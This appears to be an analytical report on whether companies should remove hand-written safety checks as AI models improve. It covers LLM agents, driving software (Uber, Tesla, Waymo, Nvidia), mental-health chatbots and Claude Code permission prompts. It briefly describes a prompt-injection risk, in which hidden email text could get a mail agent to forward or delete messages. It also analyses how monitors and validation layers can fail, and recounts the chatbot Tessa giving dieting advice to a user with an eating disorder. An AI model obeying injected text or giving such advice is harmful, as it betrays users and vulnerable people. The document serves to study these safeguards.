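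A written check can also make a general method work. *Scaffold Wisely* (Sengottuvelu, 2025) describes an agent at Ramp, which sells expense-management software. The agent reads spreadsheets of card transactions from other providers, each with its own layout. Ramp considered writing code by hand for the 50 most common providers, and then adding a model to identify each column. In the third design, the model writes its own conversion code and tests it with a written verifier. A single attempt was too unreliable, but 50 attempts in parallel worked very well. This takes perhaps 10,000 times as much computing as the hand-written code but probably costs less than a dollar.

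If each attempt had a 10% chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one of 50 would succeed 99.5% of the time, but Ramp would still need a way to tell which one. The verifier lets Ramp use extra computing to get a better result, which is broadly in line with the bitter lesson. Waymo similarly prefers fewer, larger models for driving but keeps a separate check on their output.

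### Better models with greater reach

Even a rule that costs very little would be pointless if models never made the mistake it prevents. Newer models do resist attacks better and break written policies less often. However, the expected harm also depends on how much the firm allows its agent to do:

expected harm = *N* × *p* × *L*,

where *N* is the number of tasks, *p* the chance that a task goes badly wrong and *L* the average loss when it does. An agent that handles a million tasks a month, fails once in 10,000 and loses $200 each time costs the firm $20,000. A new model might fail only once in 100,000. If the firm then gives it five times as many tasks and lets it pay suppliers as well as customers, so that the average failure costs $5,000, the monthly loss rises to $250,000. The model is ten times as reliable, but the expected harm is 12.5 times as large.

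These figures are invented, but firms often remove limits so that an agent can do more. Sengottuvelu demonstrated an experimental email program in which a language model replaces the server code. The model receives the account's access token and can write and run its own programs. When the user clicks on a message, the software passes the click to the model, which determines what to fetch and display. The code behind that click in an ordinary email program can only open the message, but here hidden text in an email might get the model to forward or delete other messages. The demonstration used a test account, and Sengottuvelu said that such software barely works yet. A better model would make it work and would probably resist more attacks, but a successful attack could still reach the whole mailbox.

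Rare failures may also persist while average quality improves. Econlib summarises a January 2026 paper in which the economist Joshua Gans models an AI system's knowledge as points on a landscape with gaps between them. More scale narrows the average gap, but users' questions still land in wide gaps more often than the average suggests. If one gap is 1 unit wide and another is 9, the average width is 5, but a question that lands at random has a 90% chance of falling in the wider gap, so the average width users encounter is 8.2. This theoretical result does not measure how often current systems fail, but it is a reason not to infer the rate of rare errors from a rising average score.

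### Rules that have outlived their purpose

The argument for removal is strongest for rules that a firm wrote because an older model had poor judgement. In the refund example, suppose that 1,000 claims above the $200 limit arrive each month, averaging $340, and that the older model would wrongly approve 30% of them. Sending them all to staff costs $4,000, at $4 each, and prevents $102,000 in wrong payments. If a new model would wrongly approve only 1%, the rule prevents $3,400 in wrong payments but still costs $4,000. The rule costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below about 1.2%.

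At that point, the retailer should raise the limit but would be unwise to abolish it. Without a limit, a single successful deception could lead to a payout of any size. Fraudsters who noticed the change would also send more and larger claims, so an error rate measured on ordinary customers would no longer apply.

Keeping outdated rules can make a product less safe. When developers switch off an overly narrow gate, as Mondl and colleagues reported, they also lose its useful rules. *Agent Harness Engineering* warns that each rule added to the prompt makes the others matter less, because they compete for the model's attention. A policy gate doesn't have this problem, because the model doesn't have to read its rules. A firm with a better model can therefore reasonably shorten its prompt and leave the gate unchanged.

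### JSON and constrained decoding

Engineers have already applied a version of the argument to the code that handles models' output. Software often exchanges data in JSON, a text format of named fields and values. One missing bracket can make a whole message unreadable, and early language models often made such mistakes. Sengottuvelu wrote Jsonformer, one of the first libraries to force valid output. It filled in the fixed parts, such as brackets and field names, and had the model generate only the values. Sengottuvelu now describes it as scaffolding for models that were too weak to write JSON, and recalls deleting more and more code like it as models improved.

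In August 2024, OpenAI built a similar constraint, called Structured Outputs, into its own interface. The developer supplies a schema that defines the fields a message must contain and the type of each value. OpenAI had trained a version of GPT-4o to follow complicated schemas, and with training alone the model scored 93% on OpenAI's own benchmark. When OpenAI added constrained decoding, the score rose to 100%.

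A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software normally picks one. With constrained decoding, written code first works out which tokens could still lead to a valid message and sets the probability of all the others to zero. If the schema requires a number in the "amount" field, the model can't write "roughly". This code guarantees the format whichever model is in use, so it is a non-learned component even though it runs while the model is writing. The guarantee doesn't cover a message cut short by a length limit, and the value itself can still be wrong.

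Google and Anthropic have since added similar features to their interfaces. Current models probably do much better than 93% without any constraint, but even a small error rate adds up when an agent makes many calls. At 93% per call, only 75% of four-call tasks would be free of format errors. A parser detects a malformed message at once, so the application can retry, but preventing the error is simpler.

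The first premise therefore holds for libraries like Jsonformer, which most developers no longer need. But it took both training and code written by the model's provider to replace them. The receiving program still needs a parser to turn the text into fields and values before it can use the data.

A schema can also limit a model's performance if it omits the right answer. If the only permitted decisions on a refund are "approve" and "refuse", a model that needs a photograph of the damage still has to choose one. Adding "ask for more evidence" as a third option solves this without removing the constraint.

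### Telling a redundant component from a needed one

Komesarook suggests imagining a model with unlimited context that can reason through any problem in a single pass, and asking what engineers would still want around it. They could drop the parts that only make up for a model's weaknesses, but they would keep constraints that make an error impossible, records for auditors, and human approval of important decisions. Employers treat capable staff in much the same way. A shop doesn't tell an experienced manager how to write a report, but it may still limit the refunds the manager can approve alone, because anyone can be deceived and the owner decides how much to risk.

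This thought experiment identifies which parts might become redundant, but not when. *Agent Harness Engineering* advises engineers to remove a constraint only once a capable model has made it redundant. A firm can test whether a component is redundant by running past requests and new attacks through a simulated copy of its system with the component switched off, then counting the harmful and harmless actions the component would have blocked.

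How many tests the firm needs depends on how much harm a failure would do. By the 3/*n* rule, 3,000 tests without a harmful action show only that the failure rate is probably below one in 1,000. That is enough if the component only fixes formatting and a failure means a one-second retry. But if it guards 100,000 payments a month and each failure would cost $5,000, the firm could still lose $500,000 a month. The firm doesn't need these tests when another part already enforces the same limit. The syntax validator that Vercel deleted is an example, because a database rejects malformed SQL anyway.

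| Component | Still wanted with an ideal model? | What would prevent the error without it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin's fixed report sections | No | A better model | Remove once reports improve |
| Vercel's syntax validator | No | The database's own parser | Remove |
| A library like Jsonformer | No | Constrained decoding by the model's provider | Remove where that is available |
| A $200 refund limit set because of a weak model | Yes, but higher | Only the model's judgement | Raise as measured errors fall |
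| Read-only access to company data | Yes | Only the model's judgement | Keep |

Read-only access is the easiest of these to justify, because d0 exists to answer questions about the data, which never requires changing it.

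## Driving software and the removal of hand-written control code

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's factory-fitted emergency brake switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Tesla later went further and replaced most of its hand-written driving code with a trained model. Other firms have kept some form of separate check, and each firm's choice suits its business.

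### The emergency brake in Uber's test car

The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was travelling at 44 mph when its radar first detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before impact.

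Uber's software sorted each object into a class, such as vehicle or bicycle, and predicted its path from that class and its earlier positions. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the earlier positions. It switched several times between classing the woman as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and kept predicting that she would stay still or move along the next lane. It never classed her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

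The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. A hand-written rule then suppressed braking for one second while the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the human operator took over. The operator got no alert at the start of this delay. Uber said it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. That was a reasonable worry, since a car that brakes hard without cause may be hit from behind. Other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's cars in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, although some of these would have happened to any car in traffic.

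After that second, the software could brake as hard as Uber allowed only if that would prevent the collision. Braking that hard would not have prevented it, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car was moving at 39 mph just before it hit the woman.

A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that the delay was not the main problem. When the emergency began, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and moving at 19.3 metres per second (43 mph). Uber capped automatic braking at 7 m/s². If the car had braked that hard at once, its speed at impact would have been

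√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second,

or about 18 mph. But Uber also limited how fast the braking could build up, to 5 m/s³. Under both limits, immediate braking would have cut the impact speed only to about 35 mph. Police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 times the force of gravity on that road, which would have stopped it just short of the woman if the brakes had responded instantly. The limits on hard braking therefore did more harm than the one-second delay, and the late recognition of the emergency made both matter.

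The car was a Volvo XC90, which came with Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Volvo and Uber gave the NTSB two reasons why these could not run alongside Uber's software. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies, so each might misread the other's signals. The brake module also had no way to prioritize one command over the other if both systems sent one.

Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its emergency brake avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because Volvo assumed its sensors worked perfectly and had an interest in showing that its brake would have worked. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's systems available during autonomous driving, so the conflicts between the two companies' systems were evidently solvable.

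Volvo's brake was probably partly learned, since recognising pedestrians in camera images usually takes a trained model. But it was separate from Uber's software and did not depend on Uber's predictions. The NTSB found that switching it off without fully replacing it "removed a layer of safety redundancy".

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and its failure to prevent *automation complacency*, people's tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash. With Volvo's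 automatic braking also off, that one person was the main safeguard in an emergency. Uber's cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times, which would have given the operator little reason to expect a crash.

Much of what failed in Uber's car was hand-written, so the crash doesn't support hand-written driving software in general. According to Fortune, Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. That suggests a better main system could have prevented this crash, but Uber had revised the software with this crash in mind, whereas Volvo had built its brake without knowing which mistakes Uber's software would make.

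### Tesla's version 12 and the stop sign

In August 2023, Elon Musk live-streamed a drive in a Tesla running version 12 of FSD, the company's driver-assistance system. Musk said that version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++ control code and that version 12 had "basically none" (Kothari, 2023, *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*). Version 12 had no line of code for slowing at speed bumps, leaving room for cyclists or stopping at stop signs. It had learned to drive from videos recorded by other Teslas.

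Musk justified the change by arguing that a trained network can handle situations that nobody has written code for. When the car waited for two others at a roundabout, Musk pointed out that nothing in the program described a roundabout. Musk also mentioned test drives in New Zealand, Thailand, Norway and Japan. A company that sells cars in many countries has a commercial reason to prefer a system that learns local roads from video over one that requires engineers to write code for each country. Musk said the approach took a great deal of training data and expensive hardware.

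Musk was describing the code that controls driving, so the car may still have had fixed limits elsewhere. But the drive showed how removing a written rule can affect compliance with a simple legal requirement. At one stop sign, the car slowed down, rolled over the painted line and carried on. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said only 0.5% of human drivers in Tesla's data stopped fully at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted.

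Hand-written code can require a full stop with one condition, that the car may not cross the line until its speed has reached zero. A model that learns by imitation has no such condition. It learns to copy the drivers in its training videos, nearly all of whom rolled through. Only 5,000 in a million clips of drivers at stop signs would show a full stop, by Elluswamy's figure. Tesla could discard the other 995,000 or give the full stops more weight in training. Each full-stop clip would have to count 199 times for full stops to make up half of what the model learns from, and nearly 20,000 times for them to make up 99%.

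Even then, the model might learn to stop fully only when another car is coming, since that is probably why many drivers who stop fully do so. Engineers can add staged or simulated examples, or reward full stops directly, but they then have to measure whether this worked. If the car stops fully at 3,000 signs in a row, they can conclude by the 3/*n* rule only that it probably fails less than once in 1,000 stops. A driver who passes ten stop signs a day could still see three or four failures a year.

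A hand-written validator could enforce the stop whatever the model had learned, but it would need a map or a trained model to detect the sign, and either can be wrong. The rule would also need exceptions, for example when a police officer waves traffic through.

Hand-written code can also make a car break the law. In February 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in the US because a test version of FSD could roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph if it detected no traffic or pedestrians nearby. Tesla had added this feature deliberately and disabled it with a software update. Version 12 learned the same behaviour from its training videos, so engineers had no single feature to turn off.

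The law requires a full stop even when the road looks empty, partly because drivers sometimes fail to see someone coming, and a camera system can make the same mistake. If almost everyone makes rolling stops and few crashes result, a firm might reasonably see a full stop as an inconvenience to its customers with little benefit, but stopping gives the car more time to detect a cyclist it missed.

### The inquiry into traffic violations

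The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating whether cars running FSD break traffic laws. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened the inquiry on 7 October 2025. It covers an estimated 2.88 million vehicles and began with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries, but no deaths. Most of the reports describe cars that drove into intersections against a red light, in some cases after stopping first, or entered lanes meant for oncoming traffic.

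Several of the red-light incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since dealt with the problem there. Tesla might have done so by correcting a map, training the model further or adding a hand-written exception, so the repair doesn't show what went wrong.

In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) counted 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from manufacturers and four media reports. It asked Tesla for detailed records of each incident, including the software version, the driver's actions, and whether the car had identified the signal correctly. Jain's *Tesla Buys Time On FSD Probe* (2026) reported that NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 February 2026 to review 8,313 potential violations. Tesla had said that its keyword searches returned many unrelated items, so that number is not a count of actual violations. In March 2026, Electrek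 reported that the inquiry was still running.

The inquiry has not shown that the missing rules caused the violations. NHTSA is focusing on whether drivers get enough warning to step in, because FSD is a driver-assistance system and the driver is legally responsible for the car. The inquiry covers all versions of FSD, including those that ran on Tesla's old C++ code.

The answers to NHTSA's questions could help to separate the possible causes. If a car ran a red light because its software misidentified the light as green, a written rule against entering on red would not have stopped it, because the rule would have relied on the same error. If the software identified the red light correctly and the car went anyway, a written check on its planned path could have stopped it. Some owners complained that FSD had failed to detect or display the right signal, which suggests misidentification in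 those cases. The records could also show whether violations per mile rose or fell after version 12, although Tesla changed its cameras, computers and training data over the same years.

In October 2024, after four crashes, NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into FSD in poor visibility. It is examining how well Tesla's cameras work in glare, dust and similar conditions, and whether the car warns the driver when visibility is too poor for them. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD had not detected the poor conditions, or had not warned the driver until immediately before the crash. NHTSA has since moved the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage (NHTSA, 2026).

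Tesla began phasing out radar in 2021, and the visibility inquiry is much more relevant to that decision than to the removal of driving rules. A written rule to keep a safe distance from the car ahead would not help if the cameras could not see that car. NHTSA found a further group of crashes in Tesla's responses and said that in each one, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

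NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition, received in September 2026, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. The petitioner supplied links to three videos, and NHTSA is deciding whether to investigate. If the allegation is true, a validator like the one in Bhanot's demonstration could hold the car to the limit, but only if it had information on when the limit was in force, because many school-zone limits apply only at certain hours or while a light is flashing.

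### Wayve and the case against written rules

Wayve, a London company founded in 2017, also uses end-to-end learning, but it sells driving software to carmakers instead of making its own cars. Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026) reports that the company has raised $2.8 billion from investors and partners, including Nvidia, Mercedes-Benz and Nissan. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, wants the software to work in "any vehicle, any brand, and anywhere around the world".

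Kendall expects Wayve to enter new markets quickly because it does not have to map roads or write code for local driving habits. Wayve says it has tested the system in hundreds of cities without such preparation. If each new city took a team six months to map and code, covering 100 cities would take 50 team-years, and the work would continue as roads changed. A firm that can skip this work can offer carmakers a lower price or an earlier launch.

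Wayve's vice president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, also made a safety argument, saying that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations its writers did not foresee, while human drivers stay safe by becoming more cautious. The Uber software's failure to predict the woman's path fits this description well.

The argument is much weaker against a limit that doesn't depend on recognising the situation. The rule "do not drive faster than you can stop within the clear road ahead" covers a woman with a bicycle, a fallen tree or a loose horse without an engineer having to foresee any of them. It still depends on sensors to detect that the road isn't clear, and it could make a car very slow in dense traffic. But it also requires the car to slow down when less of the road is visible, the kind of caution Badrinarayanan recommends.

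Wayve's customers can't easily tell how its software will behave. Nissan plans to use the system in its Elgrand van in Japan during the year ending in March 2028. Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, called it the "most advanced" but said it was "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions". The software produces a map of the paths it rates as safe, which might help an engineer understand a decision. But the map would not let Nissan predict the car's behaviour the way someone can predict the refund gate's behaviour by reading its $200 limit.

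Siddartha Khastgir, professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, thought that end-to-end systems should be faster to develop and bring to market, but would not say that either approach was safer. Koopman, the safety engineer who had criticised Tesla's figures, said Wayve's way of handling unusual situations was one of several that might succeed, and expected safe driverless systems across the US to take at least another decade. Both views support Wayve's commercial argument more than its safety argument.

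### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo also relies heavily on trained models, but it puts a separate check after them, an arrangement that resembles the Simplex pattern. In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* described an onboard layer that compares every path the driving model proposes with physical limits and traffic law. The layer acts as "a hard backstop" if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

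However, Waymo calls this layer "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI, so parts of it may be learned guards by the retraining test. Ordinary code can calculate whether a car at 40 mph has room to stop before an obstacle. Predicting whether a pedestrian on the kerb is about to cross, in which case the law requires the car to give way, involves interpretation and probably needs a trained model. Waymo's description does not separate the two kinds of check, so outsiders can't tell how much the layer guarantees.

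The checking layer's independence is also uncertain. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* explains that the company's main model turns sensor data into a structured description of separate objects and their positions, and into internal signals that only other models can use. The structured description makes it possible for code to check a path by comparing it with a list of objects. But the same main model architecture also produces some of the signals used for validation. If the model misses a cyclist and the checking layer has no other source of information, both will treat the space as empty.

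Waymo has not rejected the bitter lesson. It says it replaced many small modules with a few large models so that data, "rather than brittle human priors", would determine what mattered. Its cars also use detailed maps as another source of information alongside their sensors. Waymo and Wayve use the word "brittle" for much the same problem, but they draw different conclusions about the final check. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*).

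Waymo's scale gives it a commercial reason to be cautious. If its fleet drives five million miles a week and a dangerous error happens once in ten million miles, Waymo would see that error about every two weeks. Someone who drives their own car 12,000 miles a year would expect to see it about once in 830 years. Waymo's cars also have no driver who could correct the error or be blamed for it, so a check that catches rare errors is worth more to Waymo than to a company selling software that a driver supervises.

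Axios pointed out that stricter safety standards would also suit Waymo because it has a long head start. Waymo published its lessons partly to answer rivals who say that better AI offers a shortcut. Its argument that everyone needs sensors, maps and checks could still be right, but the company has spent more than 15 years on them and so has a commercial reason to make it.

### Nvidia's second driving system

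Nvidia went furthest in keeping older driving software. Its design with Mercedes-Benz runs two complete driving systems in the same car. One uses Alpamayo, a model trained end to end from camera images to driving commands. The other is a conventional system that engineers can trace step by step, and TechInformed describes it as rules-based. A separate component selects which system should drive.

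In Rev's transcript *NVIDIA at CES 2026*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said nobody could know Alpamayo was perfectly safe "until you drive it forever". He said the second system had taken about five years to build, then corrected this to "some six, seven years actually". Nvidia's self-driving team has several thousand people, though Huang didn't say how many worked on the second system. Even 200 engineers at $300,000 a year each would cost $360 million over six years.

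A newcomer would have to pay for all of this before selling a car. Nvidia had already done much of the work, so it mainly had to decide whether to keep maintaining the older system. A hand-written fallback is therefore cheaper for an established developer than for a new one, but an established developer may still abandon it, as Tesla did when it replaced a large body of working code.

The value of Nvidia's fallback depends on the component that chooses between the systems. Huang said Alpamayo drives when this component is confident that Alpamayo can do so safely, and the conventional system takes over otherwise. In a Simplex design, the monitor would check whether the car could still recover after carrying out the learned system's command. A check based on confidence gives a weaker guarantee, because a trained model can assign high confidence to a wrong output. If Alpamayo misclassifies a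 white lorry as open sky with high confidence, the conventional system may never get control.

日経ビジネス電子版's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a later, sponsored report from a Japanese industry conference in September 2026, suggests a more direct comparison. It says that both systems propose a path, and an arbitration layer evaluates the paths in real time and selects one. That would let the layer reject a dangerous path even when Alpamayo was confident in it. The protection still depends on how the layer judges the paths and on whether the two systems make different mistakes.

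Mercedes has its own reason to accept a more cautious design, because it sells expensive cars and a serious crash could damage its reputation across its whole range. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Mercedes chief executive Ola Källenius said "sorry is not going to cut it" when a 4,000-pound object is moving at 50 mph, and that a carmaker does not have to be first. A new software company with no cars on sale has less to lose from a crash than Mercedes does, and a late launch would hurt it more.

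Nvidia can profit from either approach because it sells the computers that run driving software, and a car with two driving systems needs plenty of computing. Nvidia and Mercedes are also among Wayve's investors and partners, so neither is committed solely to keeping a conventional system.

At the same conference, Yuji Fujita of the consulting firm PwC said designs combining written safety constraints with end-to-end AI had become the mainstream. His assessment isn't backed by a count of products, but together with Waymo's and Nvidia's designs, it suggests many firms have replaced hand-written driving code while keeping some hand-written limits. Commercial pressure appears strongest against code that must cover every road and situation, because that code costs the most and slows expansion. A small check on the final path costs less and can stay the same from city to city, apart from differences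 in traffic law.

### What crash data can settle

Good crash records can show whether a safeguard would have helped in a particular crash. The NTSB had records of the Uber car's speed, the software's predictions and the operator's movements, and Volvo could simulate how its automatic braking would have responded to the same events. Investigators can rarely do this for crashes involving privately owned cars, because the manufacturer holds most of the data.

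In *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, Lambert (2026) matched a July 2025 crash in New Jersey to one of Tesla's reports to NHTSA. A Tesla ran a stop sign and hit a car driven by Stephen Field, aged 82, who died. Tesla's report confirmed that a driver-assistance system was on, but Tesla withheld other details from the public, and Lambert could not say whether the system was FSD or the older Autopilot. The missing stop-sign rule may explain the crash, but a car running Autopilot might not have been using the end-to-end model, and the driver might have been pressing the accelerator.

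In July 2026, the NTSB found that the driver in a fatal Texas crash had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden the system (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). The car hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) identified the system as FSD. A report that FSD was on therefore does not show that FSD caused the crash, let alone that a hand-written rule would have prevented it.

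Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, described three further deaths in which Tesla had reported that one of the systems was on, but redactions in the federal records again left it unclear what the software had done. In the visibility inquiry, Tesla also said that limits in its own data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying all relevant crashes, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

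Comparing companies' crash rates does not isolate the effect of hand-written safety checks such as Waymo's validation layer. Waymo claims more than a ten-fold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers, but its cars also have lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar and detailed maps, and they operate only in areas that Waymo has chosen. Any of these could account for part of the reduction. Tesla's figures also reflect the work of attentive human drivers.

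A fair test would run the same driving software with and without the check, but measuring the effect on rare crashes would take a lot of driving. Suppose the check halves the rate of fatal crashes from two to one per 100 million miles. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, a firm would need about 2.4 billion miles with the check and as many without it. Each distance is roughly 12 times what Waymo's cars have driven without a human driver. A test based on crashes ten times as common would take a tenth of the distance, but those might not be the crashes the check was meant to prevent.

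Firms could learn much more from the check's own records. Each time the check overrides the driving model, the car can save both the rejected path and the one it followed. Engineers can then simulate the rejected path to estimate whether it would have led to a crash, much as Volvo did for its emergency brake. They could also estimate how often the check blocked a safe path and made the car brake or swerve unnecessarily. A simulation can be wrong about how other road users would have reacted, but the firm would have thousands of overrides to study instead of a handful of deaths. Waymo already saves and simulates difficult driving events to improve its software. If it published how often its validation layer intervened, and how many of those interventions prevented a simulated crash, outsiders could judge the layer separately from the rest of the car.

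## Chatbots and software agents: rules dropped, made optional or restored

A software firm can remove a written rule from a chatbot or coding agent with an ordinary update, and the organisation that relies on the rule may not notice. This happened to the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, in 2022.

### Tessa's script

NEDA's website offered a chatbot called Tessa to visitors at risk of an eating disorder. Researchers at Washington University, Stanford and other universities had written Tessa's replies in advance and arranged them in a decision tree. The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) reports that the researchers tested Tessa in a clinical trial and considered it effective after following up with users six months later.

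Tessa's script guaranteed that it would send only sentences people had written. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team, said in Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) that the researchers chose this design because they thought AI wasn't ready for these users.

The company Cass ran the software for NEDA free of charge. In 2022, Cass added a generative component to its chatbots, including Tessa, so they could compose new answers. Its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, called this a "systems upgrade" and said NEDA's contract covered it. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass never told the charity and that NEDA would not have agreed. In a news report in the AI Incident Database, a NEDA spokesperson, apparently unaware of the change, described Tessa as "a rule-based, guided conversation".

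In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people like her. Tessa told her she could lose one to two pounds a week by eating no more than 2,000 calories a day and at least 500 fewer than she burned. NEDA took Tessa offline less than a day after receiving her screenshots.

Rauws said Cass had limited the generative component to authoritative sources and attached disclaimers to its answers. Neither safeguard addressed the danger that standard dieting advice, even from a reputable source, can harm someone with an eating disorder. A validator that rejected any reply with a calorie target would have blocked the most specific advice Maxwell received.

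An earlier complaint is less clearly the fault of generative AI. In October 2022, Tessa advised a tester to choose "healthy" snacks over crisps, which the tester considered harmful to people with eating disorders. Rauws said this text was part of the script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. If Rauws is right, Tessa would have kept repeating the sentence until someone deleted it from the script. Deleting it would have removed it for good, whereas a generative model can give the same advice in other words. Rauws also said that Cass had corrected one unsuitable generated answer in early 2023, before Maxwell's conversation.

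Rauws gave no commercial reason for the change beyond improving the product. Cass made the change across its chatbots, and keeping a separate scripted version for a client that paid nothing would have cost extra, which may have played a part. Nobody has published how often Tessa gave harmful answers. After news that NEDA was closing its telephone helpline, many people went to the site to test the chatbot with questions about weight loss, so the failures may have been rare in ordinary use.

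### Woebot and the cost of authorisation

Woebot, a therapy chatbot launched in 2017, used scripted replies written by people for as long as it ran. When a trained classifier detected worrying language, the app offered a list of helplines. Woebot Health, its maker, advertised the script as an advantage. The company's booklet for healthcare providers, *Woebot, your behavioral health copilot* (2024), contrasts the app's "structured rule-based approach" with generative AI and says the app had supported 1.5 million people. The company retired the app on 30 June 2025, as HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reported.

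The founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of getting marketing authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025), this was already a problem before Woebot Health tried to add generative features. The FDA had also given no guidance on how to test products built on language models. Darcy kept a team of nine to work on a new product that would not go through the FDA.

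This explanation is incomplete because the app that closed was already on sale without FDA authorisation. The company may have needed an authorised version to earn enough money, but Aguilar's summary doesn't say so. Golden and Aboujaoude (2026), in *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*, attribute the closure partly to regulatory uncertainty and partly to a general preference for generative systems. If so, competition was also a cause, but they give no data on customers who left Woebot for a generative rival.

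*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, by Campellone, Flom and colleagues, reports the company's own trial, which randomly assigned 160 adults to use either the scripted Woebot or a version with generative features for two weeks in October 2023. Satisfaction was similar in both groups, but users confirmed that Woebot had summarised their problem correctly 98% of the time with the generative version and 69% with the script. Misunderstandings this frequent give users of the scripted version good reason to try another chatbot.

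The generative version had many safeguards. Trained classifiers screened users' messages, and any that suggested self-harm never reached the language model. Microsoft's Azure service, which hosted the model, added its own trained content filter. Hand-written code then checked the format of each reply and searched it for banned words. The team reviewed all 2,207 generated replies and found none that gave medical advice, offered a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. However, one reply to a user who felt "hungover" suggested that drinking can mean having a good time.

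By the 3/*n* rule, 2,207 replies without a violation show only that the violation rate is probably below about one in 736. If 1.5 million people each received about 27 generated replies, as the participants did, a rate just under that bound would produce about 55,000 violations. The true rate could be far lower, and the script guaranteed only what Woebot said, not that it had understood the user. But a firm seeking medical authorisation would have to deal with the uncertainty about the violation rate, and it had no guidance on how to do so.

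Moen (2026), in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, written for the maker of a mental-health app, counted 1,614 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list in September 2026 and found that the list still included no generative product for a mental-health condition. The FDA has authorised narrower products, including one in July 2026 that is for some symptoms of schizophrenia and isn't conversational AI. A company can therefore get a limited digital treatment authorised if it can afford the process.

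Meanwhile, many people get advice from general chatbots that never went through it. Golden and Aboujaoude cite a national survey from late 2025 in which 19.2% of US adolescents and young adults had asked a chatbot for mental-health advice. They also cite a study in which widely used models responded inappropriately to about one in five clinically sensitive prompts, and newer, larger models were not consistently better. Woebot's closure removed a scripted option from this market, but its maker did not do what the theory of commercial pressure would predict, which is to drop the script to win customers.

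Yara AI, a generative therapy platform, also closed. Joe Braidwood shut it down the year after its launch, after concluding that it was too dangerous, according to *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (Lazzaro, 2025). Wysa, another chatbot that began with scripts, now puts generative AI inside what it calls a "deterministic framework".

### Claude Code's permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. By default, it used to ask for approval before each command or file change. Code enforced this written rule regardless of the model's assessment of the action. The rule guaranteed that users would see a prompt, but they could approve it without reading it.

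Anthropic thinks many users did not review permission prompts carefully. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of prompts, and Anthropic later put the figure at 97%. Since most commands are harmless, a high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. Users' settings are stronger evidence. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Nearly half of command-line users had written rules to approve commands automatically, and almost all of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything.

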